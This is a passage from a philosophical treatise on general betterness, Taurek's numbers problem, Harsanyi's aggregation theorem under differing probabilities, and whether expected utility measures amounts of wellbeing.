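Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, admits she is drawn to *consequentialism*, the view that you ought to do whatever would make the world go best. But she thinks nobody can say what "best" means here. Suppose my football team beats yours. I say "That's good" and you say "That's bad". She sees no way to find out which of us is right, and concludes that this is not a real question.

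According to Thomson, when people call something good, they always mean that it is good in some way. It may be a good fountain pen, or good for use in making cheesecake, or good for Alfred, or it may taste good. St Francis was good because he was just and kind, and chocolate is good because it tastes good. If both had a single property of goodness, we could ask which was better, but that question makes no sense. She infers that there is no such property. Consequentialism then fails because we can't formulate it without using "good" predicatively, as *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein 2014) explains.

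This argument doesn't count against personal betterness. Hot lemonade is probably good for Alfred if he has a sore throat, and we know what sort of fact would show that it isn't. Each person's betterness relation could still satisfy all four axioms, so we could still use the scale from 0 to 1 for the patient with the damaged knee. But without general betterness, the principle of personal good would have no meaning, because it is about which prospects are better overall.

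Thomson's own list suggests a reply, since she allows that something can be good for England. If so, it is hard to see why something can't be better for Ann, Bob and everyone else taken together, and that may be all the additive view needs. Thomson objects to a similar idea, that one event is better than another if it is "more better for more". She says it implies that I ought to make you suffer a small loss if I would gain a lot by it and nobody else would be affected. But that is an objection to a claim about what I ought to do. Someone can think the result would be better for us taken together without thinking that I may bring it about.

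*Thomson and the Semantic Argument against Consequentialism* (2003) replies that a largely parallel argument would rule out pure obligation. We could say that every "ought" is relative to the law, etiquette or somebody's purposes, and that nobody simply ought to do anything. The paper concludes that the meanings of words neither rule out pure goodness or pure obligation nor guarantee that they exist. This seems right, and it means that defenders of general betterness still need some account of what it is.

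### What a benevolent person wants

Foot reached a similar doubt by thinking about virtues. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she recalls that she couldn't get her "feet on the ground" with ideas like "the best state of affairs", though she could make sense of particular virtues. Voorhoeve explains that Foot took "a good state of affairs" to describe the kinds of things a benevolent person should want.

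But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what we may do out of benevolence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes two cases in which you are driving a jeep along a shore as the tide comes in. In Rescue I, you can save either one stranded person or five others. In Rescue II, you can save the five only by running over someone. Foot thought you may save the five in Rescue I but not in Rescue II, because people's rights against interference are stronger than their claims to help. In her view, someone who lets the five drown for this reason is no less charitable.

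Together, these ideas form an argument against a general ranking of outcomes. A "better state of affairs" is one that a benevolent person should want, and she should not want what she could get only by injustice. So there is no point of view outside the virtues from which killing the one and saving the five has the better result. On this view, outcomes can still be ranked in cases like Rescue I, where only benevolence is at issue, but betterness does not cover every outcome.

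But suppose that a falling rock kills the man on the road and so lets you reach the five. A benevolent person can surely be glad that five people lived and one died, rather than the reverse. If so, she can also compare the deaths in Rescue II, and the remaining question is how much worse the injustice makes the outcome. The additive theorist thinks this question has an answer, since an outcome includes everything that matters to its value. Foot's view implies that we cannot weigh the injustice against the lives.

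### Worse for whom?

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek 1977), six people will die without a drug. David needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines saying this to David, supposing David owned the drug, and David asking "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for David, and each of the other deaths would be worse for the person who died.

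1. A person's loss matters because of what it means to that person.
2. Nobody suffers the sum of several people's losses. If many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine as a result.
3. So five deaths are not a greater loss than one, and the numbers alone give us no reason to save the five.

If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side. He accepts that we should save five valuable objects from a fire instead of one. But he values objects for what they are worth to him, whereas he cares about a person's loss because it matters to that person.

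In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) distinguishes two claims. Taurek suggests in places that no outcome is ever worse, only worse for particular people. Then even an outcome that is worse for everyone is not worse. If we have moral reason to prevent only what is worse, we would have no moral reason to prevent that outcome, which Parfit thinks Taurek couldn't accept. The milder claim is that outcomes can be better or worse, but harms to different people don't combine. That would remove only the addition across people from the additive view.

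Parfit answers the milder claim by considering one person's headaches. Fifty minor headaches could be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in total, although she never feels that total at any one time. If "more suffering" makes sense here, he sees no reason why it shouldn't when fifty people have one headache each. Taurek could reply that only in the first case is somebody worse off for having all fifty. Parfit's argument shows that the sum makes sense, but Taurek can still deny that it matters.

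Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, argues that Taurek has to give up transitivity. Saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving only Aaron, since it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. But on Taurek's view, saving Betty instead is neither better nor worse than saving Aaron alone or saving Aaron and Alex. If this means that saving Betty is exactly as good as each of those options, then transitivity implies that saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Aaron and Alex, which contradicts the first claim.

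Weyma Lübbe tried to avoid this problem by saying that saving Aaron alone is worse than saving Betty, because the first needlessly lets Alex die. Muñoz asks for whom a needless death is worse than an unavoidable one. He also adds options so that every rescue being compared needlessly lets someone die, which brings the problem back.

Another response is to say that the rescues are incomparable, like the clarinetist's and the lawyer's careers. We could then represent an outcome by a list of numbers, one for each person, and call one outcome at least as good as another only if no number on its list is lower. This relation is transitive, and it satisfies independence if each person's betterness does. Anyone who believes in general betterness must accept at least this much, but the relation doesn't rank two outcomes when each is better for somebody.

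The additive theorist can argue against this position by appealing to chances. Suppose each of the six is equally likely to be the one who needs the whole drug. Planning to save the five gives each person five chances in six of living, while planning to toss a coin gives each only one in two. By the principle of personal good, saving the five is the better plan. Taurek can accept this and still deny that saving the five is better once we know that David is the one. To show that it is better, we also need the premise that it is *equally* good whichever person dies. On the list view, David's death and Ann's are merely incomparable, so the dispute is over whether losses to different people can ever be equally bad.

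### What an impartial person should prefer

Broome calls betterness "a mundane matter". We say that sun is better than rain, wonder whether a new job would be better than the old one, and debate the best way to deal with the suffering of refugees. Thomson could easily interpret the first two as comparisons of what is better for somebody, or for some purpose. The third is harder to interpret this way, because different plans would help different refugees. Most people would also say that an earthquake that killed ten thousand people was worse than one that killed a single person somewhere else, and Taurek has to deny this. Such comparisons are good evidence that general betterness makes sense, though not that it is complete or that numbers can represent it.

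Taurek says that if you judge one outcome to be worse, period, you have to admit that you should prefer the other, and that failing to do so is a moral shortcoming. David has no such shortcoming when he prefers his own survival to that of the five, so Taurek concludes that their death isn't a worse outcome, period. Parfit replies that we can prefer the worse outcome without moral fault if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from us.

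We can build that reply into a definition: one outcome is better than another overall if someone who cared equally about everyone should prefer it. David isn't impartial about his own death, so his preference isn't an objection to the definition. The definition also avoids Thomson's objection, because it doesn't refer to a property of pure goodness. In the football case, we can ask what a person who cared equally about both sets of fans should hope for.

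Defining betterness as what an impartial person should prefer would also help with the axioms. Broome could not complete his argument from the coherence of rational preference to the coherence of betterness, partly because a critic could say that betterness might not be coherent even if rational preference is. The definition rules out that objection. But it doesn't guarantee completeness, since an impartial person may sometimes be permitted to prefer either outcome. Nor does it refute Taurek, who thinks that someone with equal concern for all six people has no reason to prefer saving the five. It makes clear what the disagreement is about, but the case for adding has to come from elsewhere, such as Harsanyi's premises.

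### Duties, rights and agent-relative goodness

Even if general betterness exists, it may not settle what we ought to do. Broome separates consequentialism from utilitarianism's claims about personal good and adding, so someone can accept the account of good and reject consequentialism. Suppose the police can prevent deadly riots only by punishing a man they know to be innocent. Rule utilitarians can agree that this one punishment would do more good than harm and still call it wrong, because rules of justice make for a happier society. Other theories include rights that don't depend on good. The additive view is therefore compatible with Foot's verdict on Rescue II, if she accepts that the forbidden act would have the better result.

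A *teleological* theory derives what is right entirely from what is good. Some of its defenders accept that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and explain this by saying that a killing makes the outcome worse than a death we merely allow. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) objects that this undercuts the appeal of consequentialism, which came from a view of action on which only outcomes matter, not whether we kill or let die. The explanation also fails to forbid killing one person to stop someone else from killing two, since two killings are worse than one if killings are simply bad. To forbid that, the theory has to say that my killing is worse *relative to me*.

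This is *agent-relative* goodness, which replaces the single relation of general betterness with one for each agent. It differs from what is good for me, since refusing to kill might be very bad for me. Some agent-relative views satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Suppose Ann's mother gives Ann's good three times the weight of Bob's, and Bob's mother does the reverse. A weighted sum represents each mother's ranking, but no choice of scales for Ann and Bob makes both sums unweighted. So there is no longer one total that everyone has reason to increase.

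A ban on killing fits less well. Suppose that each of the six people in Rescue II is equally likely to be the one on the road. Each then has a five in six chance of living if I drive on, and a one in six chance if I stop. Driving on is better for everyone, so a ranking that puts it lower, even relative to me, violates the principle of personal good. The ranking could avoid this only if being killed harmed the victim over and above dying. If living has value 1 and drowning has value 0, the extra harm would have to be more than 4, which is hard to believe of someone who never sees the jeep coming.

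Parfit shows how to allow for an agent's special position without making goodness relative. Most of us think that a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, but that a bystander who could easily save either should save the life. Taurek rejects the claim about the bystander, because he thinks others may do for the man whatever he may do for himself. Parfit sees the man's permission as a permission to save *his own* arm. On that view, the stranger's death is the worse outcome whoever is choosing, but the man may allow it and the bystander may not.

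## Whose probabilities fix the goodness of a prospect

If Taurek's six people are equally likely to be the one who needs the whole drug, a plan to save the five is the better prospect for each of them. That argument, like every other calculation so far, relies on given probabilities, but people disagree about how likely things are. This disagreement is a serious problem for Harsanyi's theorem as a theorem about preferences, and may be less of a problem if the theorem is about goodness.

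### The Probability Agreement Theorem

Harsanyi assumed that probabilities were objective and that everyone knew them. Later writers let each person have her own probabilities, which led to what Broome calls the *Probability Agreement Theorem*. According to this theorem, if each person's preferences and society's preferences are coherent, and society's also satisfy the Pareto principle, then they must all assign the same probability to every event. Letting probabilities differ therefore adds less generality than it seemed to, because the theorem's conditions require them to be the same.

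If a bet on rain matters only to Ann, the Pareto principle requires society to rank it as she does. Society can do this for every such bet only by using Ann's probability of rain. For bets that matter only to Bob, it must use Bob's. If Ann thinks the chance of rain is 70% and Bob thinks it is 40%, society would have to use both numbers. If it gave Bob's interests no weight and used Ann's probability, it would be indifferent to a bet that Bob wants and that affects nobody else, which also violates the principle.

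Since people rarely agree about all probabilities, social preferences can hardly ever be both coherent and Paretian.

### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight at dawn, though either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers the duel to no duel. By the Pareto principle, society should prefer it too. But the two men's utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a society that weighs the men equally will prefer no duel, whatever probabilities it uses.

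Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. According to Mongin, only people's reasons for their preferences, not the preferences alone, could give an outside observer a reason to rank the bridge above no bridge, and here those reasons conflict. Savage's version of expected utility theory implies that there are infinitely many such cases if two people have different probabilities and opposite tastes about some pair of outcomes.

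In *Weighing Goods*, Broome rejected the Pareto principle as an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what individuals prefer with what is good overall. He thought we should link preferences with what ought to come about, as democracy does, or link individual good with general good. Perhaps the gentlemen should be free to fight because they prefer to, but their preferences don't make the duel better.

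The principle of personal good doesn't support the duel. If the first man's chance of winning is $q$, the duel is worth $6q - 5$ to him and $1 - 6q$ to his opponent. It is better than no duel for the first man only if $q$ is above 5/6, and for his opponent only if $q$ is below 1/6, so it can't be better for both.

This solution depends on using the same $q$ for both men. McCarthy discusses a version of the Pareto principle that is already about goodness, on which a prospect is better overall if it is better for each person *relative to that person's own probabilities*. The duel is then better again, although not duelling is certain to have the better outcome. Replacing "prefers" with "is better for" therefore solves the problem only if the same probabilities apply to everybody.

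### Restricting the Pareto principle

Someone who wants to keep Harsanyi's theorem about preferences can restrict the Pareto principle instead. The economist Peter Hammond proposed applying it to outcomes but not to prospects, and Broome once argued for this too. Ex post egalitarians accept the same restriction because they are concerned about inequality, whereas the argument here is that democracy may require society to respect what people want but not what they believe.

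Broome later raised the strong objection that no preference is free of beliefs about probability. How much you want to swim depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp, and how much you mind cramp depends on how likely you think you are to drown. However far we follow this chain, the next outcome is uncertain too. Bolker-Jeffrey theory builds this in by letting us divide any prospect further. Broome doesn't think the objection is conclusive, since complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes. That reply works better for goodness than for preference. There may be a fact about how good a complete history of the world is for Ann, but neither she nor anyone else has preferences among complete histories that a government could consult.

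Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep the principle for prospects but count unanimity only if some single belief could justify everyone's preference. They accept trades that rest on different tastes, since tastes can't be wrong, but if two people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. The duel fails this test because a single belief would have to put the first man's chance both above 5/6 and below 1/6.

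Mongin considered a stricter rule, that unanimity counts only if people agree about both probabilities and utilities. He rejected it because even shared beliefs can mislead. Suppose one ball in a hundred in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who drew a black ball would expect a total of zero, which is even, so an observer who hears both statements can be certain that both drew white and the total is two. Yet each person, reasoning correctly from what they had seen, gave an even total a chance of only 1%.

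Another option is to combine beliefs and values separately. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto principle only to prospects whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of individual utility functions, and its probability for any event is a combination of individual probabilities with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights on their probabilities, society gives each gentleman an even chance of winning, so the duel is worth −2 to each of them.

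The urn is a problem for this method too. Any weighted average of 1% and 1% is 1%, but the observer should be certain. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection, that the restricted principle can commit society to a ranking that everyone would reject if they pooled their private information.

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives up the Pareto principle altogether and instead requires society to defer to each person about prospects in which only her own outcome is at stake. A modified form of this condition, for people with different beliefs, again makes society's probabilities a combination of individual ones. Combining probabilities may be a fair way to settle a dispute, but it may ignore most of the evidence about, for example, a bridge, and we should look at that evidence if we want to know how likely the bridge is to collapse.

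### Planners and imprecise beliefs

The theorem may be so severe only because it assumes that everyone has exact probabilities. Several economists have studied people who regard a range of probabilities as plausible and judge one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range. In 2016 Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed that a planner can then satisfy the Pareto principle and give everyone some weight if all the ranges overlap. If Ann puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70% and Bob puts it between 40% and 55%, the planner can use a figure between 50% and 55%.

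Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this result can fail when people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. The planner must then ignore somebody unless there is a probability distribution that everyone finds *most* plausible. If Ann's most plausible figure is 52% and Bob's is 51%, the planner must ignore somebody even though their ranges overlap.

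Even people with the same range of probabilities can agree spuriously. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians, also called Ann and Bob, who must choose between a reform and the status quo. The status quo gives each of them 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both think the probability of the first state is between 20% and 80%.

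At 80%, the reform is worth 10 to Ann, so she doesn't judge the status quo to be at least as good. Neither does Bob, because the reform is worth 10 to him at 20%. By the principle that Kurata and Nakamura also applied to uncertain tastes, society must not judge the status quo to be at least as good either. But the reform's values to Ann and Bob add up to −40 in both states, so a planner who weighs Ann and Bob equally must judge the status quo better. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's tastes are sufficiently varied, the planner can satisfy this principle only by following one person's tastes or by giving weight only to people who share a single exact probability distribution.

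They then limit the principle to cases in which people's tastes agree. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so that it is better than the status quo only if the first state's probability is above 70%. Ann puts that probability between 60% and 80%, and Bob between 20% and 30%, so neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. A planner who adopted Ann's highest figure, 80%, would judge it better. The limited principle prevents this. Whenever one figure is picked from each person's range, the planner's range must include some average of those figures. For Ann's 60% and Bob's 30%, that average is at most 60%, which is too low to favor the reform.

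The conflict in the original example came from judging Ann's prospects at 80% and Bob's at 20%. It is less troubling for goodness. If the evidence supports only a range from 20% to 80%, neither option is at least as good as the other for Ann, or for Bob. But on the additive view, the status quo is better at every probability in the range. The principle of personal good doesn't forbid this, because it applies only when one option is at least as good as the other for everyone.

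### Chances, evidence and credences

If betterness requires one set of probabilities for everyone, we need to know which set it is. One answer is objective chance. McCarthy points out that a good theory of chance may cover a radium atom's decay or a coin toss but not a run on a particular bank next year. The bank run may have no definite chance, or one that nobody can discover.

Even where chances exist, they can be the wrong probabilities to use. Jackson's doctor has one drug that would bring her patient partial relief and two others, one of which would cure him and one of which would kill him. She can't tell which is which. Facts about his body already settle which drug would cure him, so that drug's chance of curing him is at or near 1. The chances therefore make it the best prospect, even though the best prospect given her evidence is the drug that would bring partial relief.

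We could instead use somebody's *credences*, meaning how strongly she believes things. Savage's axioms require credences to be consistent with one another but not to be sensible. McCarthy gives the example of a person who thinks the world will probably end before teatime. If we used her credences, we would conclude that it would be better for her to spend all her savings this morning, but it plainly wouldn't be.

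The most plausible answer is that the goodness of a prospect depends on the credences that the evidence supports. But different people have different evidence. Suppose a pharmacist who knows that drug B is the cure tells the doctor, "You ought to use drug B." The pharmacist seems right, though a moment earlier it seemed right for the doctor to choose partial relief. McCarthy explains this by saying that the pharmacist's remark gives the doctor new evidence. If the pharmacist says nothing, however, drug B is the best prospect relative to the pharmacist's evidence and a reckless gamble relative to the doctor's. Jackson accepted a similar result for "ought", and called the many oughts "an annoying profusion".

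"Better in prospect" is still well defined if a prospect's probabilities are part of its description. A 70% chance of full recovery is then better than a 60% chance, whoever is judging. We can state the four axioms and Harsanyi's theorem in these terms without deciding where the probabilities come from. We have to decide that only when we ask which prospect a real operation offers. Two advisers with different evidence can therefore accept the same theory of good and rank the same two operations differently. Each ranking is consistent with the theorem as long as the adviser uses one set of probabilities for everybody.

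McCarthy thinks the choice between kinds of probability is partly ethical. Someone who sees ethics mainly as coordinating action to achieve good outcomes may accept only objective chances, and accept that many cases have no answer. Someone who sees it as a fair compromise between people with different beliefs and goals may count everyone's own credences, however irrational, but would then have to accept that the duel is better.

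### Alice and Ms Smith

Choosing one person's credences still doesn't settle people's prospects. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick her out. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that someone can believe something of the evening star without believing it of the morning star, because she doesn't know that both are Venus. Similarly, someone can believe something of a person under one description but not under another.

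*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* gives the example of a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of a drug and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. She learns that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late, but she has no idea which of them is Alice. As in the earlier drug case, a full dose has a value of 10, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. Penelope can give the whole dose to the first to arrive or split it between the two.

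| | If Alice is Ms Smith | If Alice is Ms Jones | Expectations of Alice and Belinda | Expectations of Ms Smith and Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Alice 10, Belinda 0 | Alice 0, Belinda 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 0 |
| Split | Both 4 | Both 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

"First come, first served" is better for both Alice and Belinda, but worse for Ms Jones, who is one of them. Penelope has only one set of credences, yet the principle of personal good favours this option when the two people are called Alice and Belinda, and favours neither option when they are called by their other names.

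The problem also arises when the patients' names are familiar. Suppose a coin has rolled under the sofa and we can't see how it landed. We can define "the F" as Chris if it landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and "the F*" as the other one. These descriptions pick out the same two people as their names do, but the prospects attached to them may differ. Allowing only morally relevant descriptions would require deciding which those are, a moral choice that the principle was supposed to do without.

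Mahtani considers two ways to complete the principle. On the permissive reading, an option is better if it is better for everyone under *some* way of picking people out. This reading turns out to be a version of utilitarianism. For example, if a coin decides whether "the F" is Ms Smith or Ms Jones, then "the F" and "the other person" each have an expectation of half the total, so the option with the larger total is always better. On the strict reading, which Mahtani prefers, an option must be better for everyone under *every* way of picking people out. The principle then no longer favours "first come, first served" over splitting the dose.

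Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects to the strict reading because of the conclusions it would block. Suppose a vaccine halves everyone's risk of dying but might kill a few people who would otherwise have lived. We can describe someone as "the first person on the register whom the vaccine will kill or, if there is none, the first to whom it makes no difference". The vaccine is a worse prospect for the person who fits this description, so the strict principle doesn't imply that the vaccine is better.

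The strict reading also undermines Harsanyi's theorem. The proof with the fruit relied on two coin tosses that were equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. But "the person who is Ann on heads and Bob on tails" always gets the good fruit in the toss where exactly one of them does well, and gets it only on heads in the other toss. The two tosses are therefore not equally good under every description, and the step that derived addition fails. The additive view's verdicts are unaffected, because expectations add up to the same total whichever descriptions we use. In Penelope's case the totals are 10 and 8 under both pairs of names.

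Objective chances might avoid the puzzle, since a person's chance of recovery arguably doesn't depend on what we call her. If Alice has already arrived first, her chance of getting the dose under "first come, first served" is 1, whether we call her Alice or Ms Smith. But Penelope doesn't know that Alice is Ms Smith, so she can't act on that chance, just as Jackson's doctor can't knowingly choose the drug that would cure her patient.

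## Whether the utility function measures amounts of goodness

Suppose we have settled which probabilities to use, and that what is better for each person satisfies the axioms. Every outcome then has an expectational utility for each person, but this number may not be the amount of good in the outcome for her. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in 1951. Von Neumann and Morgenstern describe a person as maximising her expected utility. We could replace each utility with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected *square root* of the new numbers, and her ranking of prospects would be the same. Averaging the original utilities is more convenient, but that doesn't make them amounts of wellbeing.

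The patient with the damaged knee had utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1. Here are those numbers and their squares, both multiplied by 100, as rival measures of her wellbeing:

| | Losing the leg | Stiff knee | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scale | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Squared scale | 0 | 49 | 100 |

On either scale, the stiff knee is exactly as good for her as a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of losing the leg, a gamble with an expected wellbeing of 70. On the plain scale, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed wellbeing of 70, so risk to her wellbeing is neutral, but on the squared scale it is only as good as a guaranteed 49, so risk to her wellbeing is bad for her.

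Suppose a surgeon has two such patients, and each outcome is as good for one as for the other. She can leave both with stiff knees, or cure one and cause the other to lose a leg. By Harsanyi's theorem we add their utilities, which come to 1.4 for two stiff knees and 1 for the alternative, so two stiff knees are better. On the plain scale, this outcome is better because it contains more wellbeing, 140 against 100. On the squared scale, it contains slightly less, 98 against 100, and is better because the wellbeing is more evenly spread. If wellbeing is measured on the squared scale, each patient's utility is proportional to its square root, so Harsanyi's sum is a prioritarian formula. A utilitarian and a prioritarian can therefore describe the same ranking differently.

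Arrow concluded that the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale has no special ethical significance, because otherwise "the tastes of individuals for gambling" would govern the distribution of income. That complaint doesn't apply to goodness, because the patient's scale comes from what is better for her, not from what she would choose. The rest of his argument still applies, since the betterness relation determines which gamble is as good as the stiff knee but not whether the stiff knee's share of the good is 49 or 70.

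### Harsanyi's critics and his reply

Harsanyi took the utility function itself to measure amounts of goodness. According to Weymark's *Harsanyi, John C* (2013), nearly all economists in the early 1950s thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities were useful for analysing individual choice but irrelevant to social welfare. Harsanyi argued in 1953 that the same cardinal measure applies to both. This committed him to Bernoulli's hypothesis, and so to the view that risk to wellbeing is in itself neither good nor bad.

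Bernoulli's hypothesis has a long history but little immediate appeal. According to Broome, Bernoulli's achievement was to show that a certain $100 can be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. But Bernoulli still assumed risk neutrality about *emolumentum*, the benefit that money brings. Dropping that assumption too would have been easy, yet apparently nobody did so for two centuries, and the theory fell into disrepute among economists because the assumption was so unattractive. In Broome's example, a person's good on a given day is simply the number of hours she spends thinking about deep problems in philosophy. Bernoulli's hypothesis implies that one hour for certain is no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds it quite plausible that the certain hour is better.

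This example is hard to judge because we naturally suppose that a second hour of philosophy does someone less good than the first. If so, the certain hour would be better even if risk itself is not bad. Adler accepts the hypothesis and notes that it allows risk aversion about income or any other ingredient of wellbeing. He asks what could justify aversion to risk in wellbeing itself, and what degree of aversion it would justify. Intuitions about such gambles are weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, since we rarely separate wellbeing from its ingredients when judging the gambles.

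The economist Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's assumption in 1976. Greaves quotes him as saying that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, which he called "V-values", matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that someone can talk about welfare without talking about V-values. John Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) formalised the criticism. The economist John Roemer later concluded that Harsanyi had confused a mathematical sum of utilities with utilitarianism.

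Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us choose exactly as utilitarians do but refuse to call a person's utility her welfare. He called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He had also argued that a utility function measures how important a person's goals are to her. Broome answers that nothing in the definition of expectational utility implies this, and that Harsanyi mistook a technical term of economics for ordinary English.

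The surgeon's case shows that Harsanyi's reply is partly right. If Sen accepted the theorem's premises, he and Harsanyi would both leave the two patients with stiff knees, whatever they called the numbers. But their agreement gives us no reason to prefer the plain scale. Someone who uses the squared scale could equally claim that Harsanyi is really a prioritarian.

### Broome's argument for the hypothesis

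Broome thinks Harsanyi's own theorem supplies a better argument. It starts from Broome's view that saying one amount of good is greater than another means that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other.

One way we weigh amounts of good is by judging risks. An even chance of full recovery or losing the leg is worse for the patient than keeping a stiff knee. Compared with the stiff knee, full recovery would be a gain and losing the leg a loss. Since the two are equally likely and the gamble is worse overall, the loss counts for more than the gain. If a greater amount of good is just one that counts for more, then the loss is greater than the gain. It is also greater in utility, at 0.7 compared with 0.3. If we compare enough gambles in this way, differences in utility always match differences in good.

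Broome admits that this part of the argument is weak, since the gamble might be worse simply because risk is bad. On the squared scale, the possible gain of 51 slightly exceeds the possible loss of 49, and the gamble is worse because it is risky.

The theorem strengthens the argument because it applies the same utilities to weighing different people's interests. If the surgeon cures one patient but the other loses a leg as a result, neither faces any uncertainty, yet the utilities of 0.3 and 0.7 still determine that the loss counts for more than the gain. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) extends the argument to weighing good at different times. If the same utilities determine how good is weighed in all these contexts, there is a strong case that they measure amounts of good.

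A prioritarian who accepts the theorem can also explain the surgeon's choice. On the squared scale, the loss of 49 outweighs the gain of 51 for a single patient because risk is bad, and between two patients because inequality is bad. She has a harder time explaining why the two are always exactly equally bad. Someone who uses the plain scale doesn't have to explain this, because on that scale neither risk to wellbeing nor inequality of wellbeing is bad in itself. This simplicity is a real advantage of Bernoulli's hypothesis, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis.

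The argument also depends on the theorem's premises. Teresa had to choose between a medicine that would give two boys utilities of 0.8 each and one that would give them 1 and 0.65. For a single boy with an even chance of 1 or 0.65 instead of a certain 0.8, the possible gain of 0.2 counts for more than the possible loss of 0.15. Between the two boys, Teresa thinks the loss to one counts for more than the gain to the other. If she is right, "counts for more" has no single meaning from which we could derive amounts of good. Broome needs the principle of personal good to rule out her judgement.

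Adler notes that in *Weighing Lives* (2004) Broome went further and used Bernoulli's hypothesis to *define* quantities of wellbeing, which means that risk to wellbeing can't be bad. In Adler's gamble, a tiny chance of a wellbeing of 41,000 didn't seem worth a likely loss. On Broome's definition, however, a life has a wellbeing of 41,000 only if it is so good that this tiny chance of it makes up for the likely loss. Someone who thinks the gamble is bad for people should then conclude that no life is that good.

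### The measure that prioritarians owe

Prioritarians hold that benefits of the same size can count for different amounts, so they must distinguish the size of a benefit from how much it counts. Those who accept Harsanyi's premises can't measure the size of a benefit by expectational utility, because a unit of utility adds the same amount to general good whoever receives it. Broome therefore thinks they must supply another measure, and he has questioned whether prioritarianism is intelligible.

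Ex post prioritarians don't need to provide this measure, because they reject the principle of personal good. Adler, for example, can accept Bernoulli's hypothesis, measure wellbeing by people's utilities and then apply a prioritarian function to them. Broome's demand for the measure applies to prioritarians who keep all three premises. The theorem is the strongest argument for their view, but it also creates this difficulty for them.

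One candidate is the intensity of feeling. Greaves describes two versions, both assuming that wellbeing is happiness. The first orders a person's possible states of happiness and counts the steps between them. If there were 40 steps between losing the leg and a stiff knee, and 60 between a stiff knee and full recovery, the stiff knee would be at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. This works only if the number of steps between any two states is finite, which is doubtful. The second uses the physical quantity that underlies happiness, if there is one, perhaps the firing rate of certain neurons.

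Both versions might give us a scale that doesn't depend on risk, but Greaves sees no reason to expect it to match how much things matter. There may be many more distinguishable states between two high levels of happiness than between two low ones, even though we would ordinarily judge the two gaps about equal. A prioritarian who adopted such a scale would also have to explain why the number of distinguishable states should matter to ethics.

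Another candidate is to compare differences in wellbeing directly, as Adler does, using a theory of measurement that David Krantz and his colleagues developed. It starts from a ranking of *differences* between lives, for example, that the step from one life to another is at least as large as the step from a third to a fourth. The ranking has to obey some simple rules. For example, if each of two steps is at least as large as its counterpart, the two together must be at least as large as their counterparts together. And no difference can be so large that a series of equal smaller steps never covers it. Given these rules and some technical conditions, we can build a cardinal scale from equal steps, without mentioning gambles.

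Adler then treats Bernoulli's hypothesis as a separate claim that could be false. The hypothesis implies that having a life at any level on the new scale for certain is exactly as good as an even gamble between a life some distance above it and one the same distance below. If this always holds, the same scales represent both the differences and the ranking of gambles. If it fails, no scale represents both, and the prioritarian has the independent measure she needs.

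It is unclear where our comparisons of differences in goodness come from. Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another. This seems too strong, since most people would say that going from a stiff knee to losing the leg is a bigger loss than going from a healthy knee to a stiff one. That judgement counts against the squared scale, on which the first difference is 49 and the second 51, but it doesn't settle whether the stiff knee belongs at 60 or 70. We may also reach these judgements by asking how much risk a person should run to avoid each loss, which would make the new scale much less independent of risk than it looks.

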